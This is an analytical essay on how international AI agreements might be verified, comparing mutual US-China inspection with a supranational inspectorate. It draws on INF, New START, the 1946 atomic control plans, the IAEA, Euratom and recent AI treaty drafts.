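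In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, which had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987. The United States offered Magna for the sake of reciprocity, Harahan explains, and the plant probably gave Moscow less useful evidence than Votkinsk gave Washington. But each government now had inspectors in the other's country, and their treatment depended on how it treated the other's inspectors. Soviet officials at Votkinsk brought up conditions at Magna so often that the American commanders frequently flew to Utah when they were home to check the conditions themselves.

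The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials announced that a missile would leave Votkinsk, but they had not yet accepted the operating and safety procedures for the X-ray machine and would not let the Americans use it. The rail car carrying the missile stood in the American compound for eight days before the Soviet side moved it out unscanned, followed by two more. The American commander photographed the first car, had its canister opened and declared that the Soviet side had denied his government its treaty rights. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the machine was running under revised procedures. The two governments settled the dispute without a ruling from any outside body, presumably because both still wanted the treaty.

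START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, extended these methods to long-range weapons. Its inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, required each party to facilitate the other's inspections and continuous monitoring, and included annexes on matters as specific as radiation detectors. The treaty expired in 2009, and the Americans left Votkinsk. New START, which followed in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

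### The same steps for data centres

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare, in advance, any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. This is weaker than a cap, since a state may go ahead with any run it declares, but the steps for verifying either would be much the same.

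Each side would begin by declaring its data centres and the number of chips at each. The INF Treaty allowed missiles only at declared sites or in transit between them, so a missile anywhere else was a breach, whatever its purpose. If an AI treaty treated chips the same way, an inspector who found 5,000 of them in an undeclared warehouse wouldn't have to prove that they had been used to train anything.

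The other side would then compare the declarations with satellite images and estimates of power use. Suppose a country declares a million chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of 1.4 gigawatts. If outsiders can estimate that total only to within 10 per cent, they could miss 140 megawatts, enough to run 100,000 chips. A run at the cap takes 70 million chip-hours on the round figures used earlier, so those chips would finish a forbidden run in about 29 days. The comparison might expose a very large secret site, but it couldn't show that a country was complying.

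A government can learn more from satellites when the other side cooperates. Under the INF Treaty, each side could ask the other six times a year to open the roofs over its long-range mobile missiles at a chosen base. The side receiving the request had to comply within six hours and leave the missiles in view until twelve hours after the request. Similarly, a government might switch off a data centre for an hour on request so that the other government could see how far power use fell.

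Inspectors would come next, but missile inspections are a misleading guide because a missile stays in storage for years, whereas a forbidden training run may last a month. If a country has 50 declared sites and receives 20 random visits a year, the chance that an inspector visits the right site during a 29-day run is about 3 per cent. Visits like those under the INF Treaty would work for counting chips. To catch a run, inspectors would need records that the operator couldn't alter afterwards, or a permanent presence like the one at Votkinsk.

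Monitoring what leaves a site is also harder, because a finished model is a file that can leave by cable, whereas a missile has to leave its factory on a rail car. Inspectors at a data centre could more usefully watch the chips going in and enforce the limits that Scher and Thiergart suggested on traffic between small groups of chips.

The number of visits would be a political choice. In early 1963, Daley recalls, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific finding. The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

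Daley expects AI to make this kind of bargaining worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. Better analysis by AI doesn't necessarily help, because a system that can spot a forbidden training run in the data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from it. His remedy is "filterability", which means letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk did something similar for missiles, since inspectors used it to check length and diameter, but a training run has no equally convenient measurement.

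Two other proposals try to make the equipment itself something that rivals can check. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a separate computing site, verified by both sides, for checks on confidential material. Each government would rely on its own engineers' examination of the equipment rather than on the other's word. (Where such a site should stand, and whether it could be neutral, is a separate problem.)

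Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, propose building the rules into the chips. A secure processor would monitor the information passing in and out of each chip and block forbidden computations. The design would be public, so that every party could confirm what the processor did, and a quorum of authorised parties would have to approve any change to the rules. With two parties and a quorum of two, each has a veto, so control is mutual. If twenty states joined and a majority were enough, the majority could outvote a member and change what its chips would run. That member would lose the easy exit that defenders of the mutual model value, because it could escape only by replacing its chips.

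Disputes would go to a joint commission. Under the INF Treaty, a Special Verification Commission met whenever either side asked, and could settle only what both accepted. Daley proposes a stronger body, a jointly governed technical secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with inventories and request access when they didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Speed would matter far more than it did for missiles. If the commission took two months to arrange a visit, the training run would be over and copies of the model might be anywhere, so the regime would have supplied what Daley calls information but not warning.

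All this assumes two parties, and critics object that such an arrangement serves the two strongest states. The INF Treaty partly supports their objection. American missiles stood in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and Soviet ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. These countries were not parties to the treaty but had to admit inspectors, though they consented through separate understandings with their allies. Chips are also spread across borders, and Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host them. Including those states as equals would be laborious, because two states that inspect each other need two sets of inspections, while twenty would need 380. So the mutual model probably has to start with the United States and China and treat the others as hosts, with little say. The defence is that a working limit on the two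 largest programmes would protect other countries more than a fairer treaty that neither would sign.

### When the inspections stop

Defenders of mutual verification argue that the right to withdraw protects a state against a partner that cheats, and the end of the INF Treaty largely fits their argument. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the United States had to base its accusation on its own intelligence.

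New START is a harder case for advocates of mutual verification, because its inspections stopped almost six years before its limits did. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after conducting 328. They began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but did not agree on one, and in August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own could not get proper access to American sites (Arms Control Association, *Russia Suspends New START*). The treaty's joint commission did not help, as it last met in October 2021 (Defense News, *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). Russia called off the meeting planned for November 2022, then refused to set a new date because of American policy on Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reported.

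In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists his conditions for returning, including an end to American support for Ukraine. That June, the United States halted Russian inspections in response and described the step as reversible, according to The Washington Times (2023). But Russia had already given up those inspections, and reciprocity punishes a state only if it still wants what it would lose.

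The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their arsenals and no active negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). During Russia's suspension, the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists says this finding came from national technical means. RFE/RL reports that Thomas Wright, a former White House official, called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension" and argued that Washington should not have kept to the limits unless inspections resumed.

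The American finding shows that a missile treaty can keep some value after inspections stop. An AI treaty would keep much less, because satellites can still count silos but no government can reliably tell from outside what another's chips are computing. A dispute over Taiwan could therefore end effective verification by both sides within a day. A similar break occurred in 2024, when China suspended talks with the United States on strategic stability over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory any time soon without a significant shift in relations.

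Reciprocity also depends on a rough balance between the states. Daley observes that a state has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival if it expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a related difficulty, the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far stronger. They are writing about American promises not to threaten other countries' survival, but the point applies to inspections too. The threat to expel a rival's inspectors won't deter that rival if it expects to be dominant soon. Mutual verification therefore looks most promising while neither side is sure of winning.

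### Deterrence instead of a treaty

One response to these difficulties is to do without the agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt by covertly spoiling training runs, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The rivals would use spies and satellites to judge when to act. Expecting this should deter governments from trying.

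The proposal keeps much of what attracts people to the mutual model. Each state relies on its own intelligence, no authority stands above it, and no state can lose its protection because a partner leaves a treaty. But the states haven't promised each other anything, so there is no compliance to judge, and the proposal is strictly surveillance backed by a threat rather than verification.

SALT I also relied on each side's own intelligence, but the parties had agreed which weapons counted and how many each could have. They had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were looking for, and they had a forum for asking about anything unusual. Under deterrence alone, a government has good reason to hide its data centres from possible saboteurs, and its rivals have reason to treat the hiding as a sign of guilt. Those rivals must also decide for themselves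 what counts as an attempt at dominance.

The threshold for accusing a rival, *F* / (*F* + *M*), becomes alarming when applied to sabotage. Here *F* is the harm from sabotaging an innocent project and *M* is the harm from missing a real bid for dominance. By this rule, a government that puts *M* at 99 times *F* should strike as soon as it thinks a bid is 1 per cent likely. The risk of war raises *F* and therefore the threshold, but frightened governments may not weigh that risk well. Patell and Guest note that fear of an American breakthrough could prompt an attack even if a decisive advantage was never technically possible. They also report wide disagreement about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Deterrence might still be useful as a backstop, because a state has more reason to declare a project if it knows its rivals could wreck an undeclared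 one.

### Looking away together

Besides falling out, the two governments might agree, perhaps tacitly, not to examine each other's programmes. American inspectors might not ask about a military laboratory near Chengdu, for example, if Chinese inspectors ignored one in Nevada.

Whether two governments are tempted to leave each other's work unexamined depends on who would be harmed. If each government's gain from keeping its own work unexamined is greater than the harm it expects from its rival's unexamined work, both do better by not checking each other. Harm to other countries does not count in this comparison, and harm to a government's own citizens counts only as far as the government cares about it.

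Both sides accepted blind spots in nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban let each side keep testing underground, and the INF Treaty exempted certain research launch sites from inspection. These terms were published in the treaties, so they aren't evidence of secret collusion. But secret collusion would leave few traces, and the private meetings of the SALT commission would have been a good place for it.

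Domestic politics made it hard for Washington to keep quiet about Soviet violations. The American government sent Congress regular reports on them, and opponents of arms control had an incentive to look for more. Beijing has no comparable opposition, but one government that is likely to disclose violations may be enough, because neither can be sure that the other will keep quiet.

Collusion is therefore least likely where a rule protects the two rivals from each other. If the US government fears a secret Chinese training run above all else, *h* is large and US inspectors will look hard for one. Collusion is more likely where the rule mainly protects someone else, such as a ban on selling surveillance systems to other governments or a duty to guard against accidents whose victims would mostly live abroad. For rules of that kind, the two governments' trust in their own inspectors gives others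 little assurance.

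## The case for a supranational inspectorate

Suppose American and Chinese inspectors each report that the other country is keeping to a training cap. Brazil and Kenya lack the satellites and spies to check for themselves, so they would have to take the inspectors' word for it, even though a dangerous model could harm their people too. An inspectorate that served every party to the agreement would send Brazil the same report it sent to the United States.

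The body in Vienna that monitors nuclear tests already works roughly like this. It runs some 300 stations that detect shock waves and radioactive gases. It gives all its member states access to the data, but leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

Defenders of an inspectorate also want a single standard for accusations. Rival governments would set different thresholds, whereas an agency would hold every party to the one they had agreed in advance.

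Its findings should also be harder to dismiss. If Washington accuses Beijing of a secret training run, Beijing can call the accusation propaganda, and countries that distrust Washington may agree. The same accusation from a team with a Brazilian leader and technicians from a dozen countries is more awkward to deny. (Governments have still accused international inspectors of bias, sometimes with reason.)

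### Counting the inspections

If each of *n* states inspects the *n* − 1 others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) inspection relationships. A single agency needs only *n*, one with each state.

| Number of states | Every state inspects every other | One agency inspects all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 193 (all UN members) | 37,056 | 193 |

With only two states, an agency needs as many inspection relationships as mutual verification does, which may help explain why Washington and Moscow managed without one. The gap widens quickly as more states join. When an eleventh state joins a group of ten, mutual verification needs 20 new relationships, while an agency needs one.

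The largest figure exaggerates the problem, since most countries have no data centre worth inspecting. Suppose only 30 countries have one, but all 193 want assurance. Mutual verification would then need 30 × 192 = 5,760 relationships, against 30 for an agency. The agency's costs would still grow with the number of sites, but it wouldn't have to inspect each site separately for each of 192 governments.

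The host country also benefits, because it has to show its data centre to only one international staff rather than to 192 foreign services. Most of those services would want to gather other intelligence during the visit. However, an agency that held every country's secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

### The plans of 1946

The purest proposal for a supranational inspectorate dates from 1946. In January of that year, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

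The consultants began by asking whether international inspectors could police national atomic programmes, and decided they couldn't. Much of the equipment used for nuclear power can also be used to make bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. They would also have to know as much as the scientists they were watching, and few good scientists would want a career in policing. Governments would also go on competing to build plants that they could later convert to making weapons.

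The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium mines, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and carry out its own research. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Inspectors who found a national plant for enriching uranium wouldn't need to ask what it was for, because no country would be allowed to have one. They would also belong to an organisation that ran such plants, so they would know what to look for.

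The Authority would spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized those on its soil, other countries would have similar plants on theirs and some time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In his version of June 1946, violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

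Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. In 1947 the Soviet Union agreed to periodic international inspections of declared plants, but it never accepted international ownership or the loss of the veto.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. The UN then had just over fifty members, most of them friendly to the United States, and the veto was the Soviet Union's only sure protection against being outvoted. An outside authority would have controlled its uranium and influenced how much nuclear power it could build. The Soviet Union would also have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. Even if the Americans had then given up the bombs as agreed, they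 would still have known how to make them.

Stalin had also ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, so perhaps no plan would have satisfied him. In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch offered everything that Locke thought independent rulers lacked, including the power to enforce a verdict. Gromyko objected to who would control that power. Whatever Stalin's motives, the objection was reasonable, because an authority that decided by majority vote could have applied the same rules to every country on paper and still left one of them permanently at the mercy of the others.

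### How the International Atomic Energy Agency checks a state

The IAEA, which opened in 1957, had much weaker powers. Governments kept their reactors and most of their independence. The agency's main task today comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

A state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has and where, and describing the design of its facilities. It then reports what comes in and what goes out. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records and with their own measurements. For each part of a facility they work out

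material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should end the year with 90. If inspectors find 89.5, they have to decide whether the missing half-kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb, so half a kilogram isn't alarming in itself. But at a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 8 kilograms. Inspectors of data centres would face the same difficulty with chip-hours, since a forbidden run can use less than 1 per cent of a large country's total.

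The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on accounting alone. Its inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. It has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

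Accounting and cameras can track only the material that a state has declared. Under the optional wider rules of 1997, inspectors may also visit other places at short notice and take dust samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Analysts then evaluate the state as a whole. They work out how it could obtain material for a bomb, and they compare its declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other governments. For some states they have enough evidence to conclude that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use, while for others they can conclude this only about the declared material.

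If something looks wrong, the inspectors report to the Director General, who informs the 35 governments on the Board. The Board can ask the state to correct the problem. It can also find that the state has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose penalties that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

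In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. The Council did not impose sanctions, and the inspectors did not get into either site.

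Governments control every step that follows an IAEA inspection, and the agency has never had to verify a limit on the strongest states. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have offered it access to some of their civilian facilities, but their weapons programmes lie outside its safeguards. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might check Brazil and Kenya thoroughly but have little authority over the United States and China.

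### Inspectors with a court behind them

A supranational nuclear inspectorate already exists. In 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. They may at any time visit any place that handles civilian nuclear material and speak to anyone who works with it.

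If someone obstructs the inspectors, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, who must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. The Commission can also punish companies directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months for breaking safeguards rules, and the court later upheld the decision.

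Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industry, a limited version of the ownership that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed. This matters little in practice, since companies may use the material largely as they like.

The Euratom treaty shows that governments can accept inspectors whom they cannot block. It also addresses the worry about domination fairly well, because a judge can stop the Commission within days. But its founders were allies that mostly trusted one another, and the treaty exempts material for defence. France built its nuclear weapons outside the inspectors' reach. The American and Chinese governments would want assurance about the kind of work that Euratom exempts.

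### Who would decide under the AI proposals

Several people have drafted or outlined proposals for an international body to check AI programmes. The proposals differ greatly in who could overrule a government, although they sound alike.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site.

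An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Inspectors would come mostly from the member states, especially those two, and a technical body would coordinate their work. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block challenge inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

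The same document sets up mutual verification between the United States and China, but for every other member it creates something much closer to a supranational authority. Before Brazil could start a run above 10^22 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The United States and China, as the two council members, could amend the agreement without Brazil's consent. They would also receive everything the technical body collected, a right the draft doesn't give Brazil.

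*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors. Its fifteen-state council would consist of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, each with one vote and no veto. The council could order a challenge inspection with eight votes. By majority, it could find that a state had broken the treaty and require it to give up AI hardware. The agency would normally keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential, but if it found a violation, it would have to give all members enough information to judge for themselves.

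A state could thus lose its chips through a vote that it opposed, which makes the agency supranational in the most important respect. The voters would still be governments, though, and could include the accused state's rivals. Gromyko faced a similar problem in 1946, when the Baruch Plan proposed removing the Soviet Union's veto over punishments for atomic violations.

One clause partly restores the veto by letting the inspected state reject members of the inspection team. A government with something to hide could reject one name after another. The draft tries to prevent this with pre-approved lists of inspectors and a rule that the state must open the site within 24 hours. Even so, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 29,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in that time. The inspectors would still find an undeclared site, which is itself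 a breach, but a copy of the finished model might already be elsewhere.

Both drafts borrow the idea of a challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but weaken it. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, whereas the AI drafts require the council to approve the inspection first. On a council of 15, an accused state could block an inspection under the drafts if eight members, including itself, withheld their support. Under the Convention's rule, it would need 12 votes against the inspection.

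*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a gentler body that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. This International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would begin by checking published documents and later try remote monitoring. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might check only a random sample of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

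Under a separate agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell large numbers of them to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield does not specify the agency's voting rules, but it looks intergovernmental because it would set standards while states controlled the exports. He thinks it would probably consist of American allies, without China.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) had earlier suggested that governments reconsider an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would have exclusive control of the most advanced AI. It names the Acheson-Lilienthal plan as the failed precedent. A monopoly modelled on Baruch's version of that plan would be the most fully supranational of these bodies.

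| Body | Who employs the inspectors | Who can order a challenge inspection | Who decides on violations | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The agency | The agency asks, and the Board can insist | The Board's 35 governments | The state can refuse entry, and five states can veto UN sanctions |
| Scher and colleagues' coalition | Mostly the member states | The United States and China together | The same two | Either of the two |
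| Superintelligence agency in the treaty draft | The agency | A majority of 15 governments | The same majority | The inspected state, by rejecting inspectors |
| Belfield's agency | The agency | Left open | The agency, as a condition for buying chips | Left open |
| Monopoly on Baruch's model | The authority | The authority | The authority, with the Security Council | No single state |

### What a monopoly would add

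Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system that supervises AI development in every country, though it might erode national sovereignty. The reasoning of 1946 supports the claim about monitoring. Inspectors wouldn't have to study what each national laboratory was doing, because none should be working at the frontier.

This reasoning applies less well to AI than to uranium. Even if a monopoly took over frontier training, countries would still have millions of chips answering customers' questions, and someone would have to check that those chips weren't training a rival model. A simple cap on the size of training runs defines a breach about as clearly as a monopoly does, because any run above the cap is a breach, whoever carries it out.

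A monopoly could reduce the temptation to cheat more than a cap would. A country that wants a better model can get one under a cap only by breaking the agreement, but under a monopoly it could wait for the joint project and share the results. The project would also train inspectors who understood the latest methods, as Lilienthal's consultants wanted. But it would have to build the systems that the cap was meant to prevent, and somebody would control them.

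### Could the agency become a world government?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, has explored how a joint project could become a world government in practice without anyone having voted for one. If AI systems learn to do AI research, the first project to build such systems might pull so far ahead that no country could resist it, and whoever governed the project would then effectively govern the world.

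This is a serious objection to a monopoly. International ownership would not help much if the project's director and a few engineers could use the system to ignore the member states. Lilienthal's consultants proposed spreading their plants around the world in case a government seized them, but a model is much easier to copy than a plant, and the project's own staff might steal it.

An inspectorate that builds nothing is less exposed. Under the treaty draft, the agency could demand copies of the models it monitored, but these would all fall below the cap. It would have no army, but any member state could use sabotage or even military force against a suspected superintelligence project, and the council would review the action afterwards. This keeps the agency weak but gives the strongest states a lot of freedom to act on their own judgment.

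The agency would still have considerable power, and some of it could grow. Its Director-General could immediately lower the permitted size of training runs for up to 30 days before the council voted. That seems a reasonable emergency power as long as the Director-General can't simply renew the order. Remote control of chips would be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let their council disable chips through built-in switches when it couldn't verify compliance. A few officials could then shut down a large part of a country's economy from another continent.

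Leaving would also be hard. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large groups of chips before leaving. This prevents it from withdrawing and then rushing into a forbidden training run. But a country that had come to see the agency as tyrannical could leave only by giving up most of its AI industry, and other states could still attack it afterwards if they believed it was building superintelligence.

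Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the monitoring in their plan, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence first and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer to someone who would prefer no agreement, but a weaker one to a defender of mutual verification, who also wants to stop the race, though without a central authority.

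A better reply is to separate the powers. The inspectorate could inspect and publish, a court could confirm or cancel its emergency orders, as under Euratom, and no part of the inspectorate would train models or hold the only key to anyone's chips. Such an agency could still make unfair decisions, but it would have great difficulty becoming a government. This reply doesn't work for the monopoly, whose purpose is to put the most powerful systems in one place.

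### Would the leading states agree?

The objection that the leading states won't consent is harder to answer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute. They add that strong states fear institutions that limit their power, because a rival might cheat or capture the institution. Current American policy fits that description, as did Soviet policy in 1946.

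Scher and colleagues reply that governments would accept an agreement if they understood the danger. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be reason enough. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and adding stricter ones later.

Fear may change minds, but it did not produce an agreement in 1946. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been destroyed less than a year before the United States, the only country with the bomb, proposed international control. Even so, it and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would give up what first. An AI agreement would start with a similar inequality. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models that had already used more computation than their cap allows. Their draft would let people go on using these models,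 so the leading countries would keep much of their advantage.

Belfield relies less on fear than on control of the chip supply. A country that wanted advanced chips would have to let the agency check its AI industry, and he thinks there are few enough suppliers to enforce this. Some steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas export-controlled nuclear equipment comes from between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This pressure could work well on a country such as Kenya or Saudi Arabia, but it would work much less well on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is building its own supply chain.

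Supporters can plausibly hope for a strong inspectorate over countries that need to buy chips. It would be of some benefit to those countries, especially if they all had equal access to its reports, and it could stop a company from moving its training runs to wherever the rules were weakest. But an agency that began among American allies would still have to persuade China to join, and China would ask who wrote the rules and how many votes it would get.

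## Which arrangement detects more violations

If the United States and China were willing to accept either kind of inspector, they would still want to know which was more likely to detect cheating. Arms control offers evidence in the provisions that negotiators wrote into treaties and in the violations that inspectors found or missed.

The provisions are easier to count. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817, built by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. More than 20 teams spent two days exploring the data online in April 2026, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Three of the resulting analyses bear on the choice of inspector, but they are short web posts, so their findings are preliminary.

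### Who inspects, according to the treaties

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* examines 99 compliance mechanisms (roughly, procedures for checking compliance) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It reports that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

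These figures are shares of mechanisms, not treaties. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements rather than 33. It gives the bilateral figure as 58 of 61 mechanisms, and the other counts can be calculated from its percentages.

| Type of agreement | Parties' own inspectors | Institutional inspectors | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
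| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Total | 78 | 21 | 99 |

A treaty with a dozen types of inspection counts twelve times in the table. The table weakens the historical case for an inspectorate a little, because even in multilateral treaties the parties' own inspectors run just over half of the mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues correctly stress, however, that institutional inspectors are about ten times as common in multilateral treaties as in bilateral ones.

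Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. This ratio apparently excludes satellites, on which the mutual treaties relied heavily. It also rests on few cases. For example, if 7 of the 21 institutional mechanisms and 3 of the 78 mutual ones used remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7. If one more of the mutual mechanisms used it, the ratio would fall to 6.5.

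The figure most relevant to cheating is from Chennery and colleagues, who found that institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, in which inspectors follow up a suspicion. Challenge verification accounts for 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms but only 4 of the 78 mutual ones. However, a right to challenge detects violations only when someone uses it, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to do so when the suspect had a great power as its patron.

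All these figures describe what negotiators chose. The negotiators might have chosen badly, or chosen an inspectorate for reasons that had little to do with detection, such as the cost of sending dozens of national teams to the same reactor.

### A score for intensity

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six variables, with a weight of 2 each for the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each for automatic triggers for inspections and coverage of the weapon's life cycle. Wan and colleagues gave less weight to independent inspectors and provisions on national technical means, which they regard as institutional architecture rather than direct checks on weapons.

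| Agreement | Who inspects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | The two parties | 58.69 |
| New START | The two parties | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | The two parties | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | The parties, by observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | The parties | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | The parties | 13.82 |

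The three treaties at the top are all bilateral, and Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral agreements produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. Part of that lead comes from the way they built the score. A treaty gains points for provisions on national technical means, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found all ten clauses against interfering with such means in bilateral treaties. (This may be a quirk of the coding, since the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains such a clause too.)

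The effect could be large. If each of the two lighter variables had a weight of 1, full marks for national technical means would add 11 points, more than the 9.87-point gap between START I and the Iran deal. But the Iran deal would gain just as much from its independent inspectors, so the two advantages might cancel out. Much depends on the weights, which Wan and colleagues chose themselves, but they published a tool that lets readers change them.

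The Iran deal, verified by an international agency, came within five points of the INF Treaty. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and admit more IAEA inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA mostly used its ordinary methods, but more often and at more kinds of site. The one new element was a channel through which Iran had to seek approval for nuclear-related imports.

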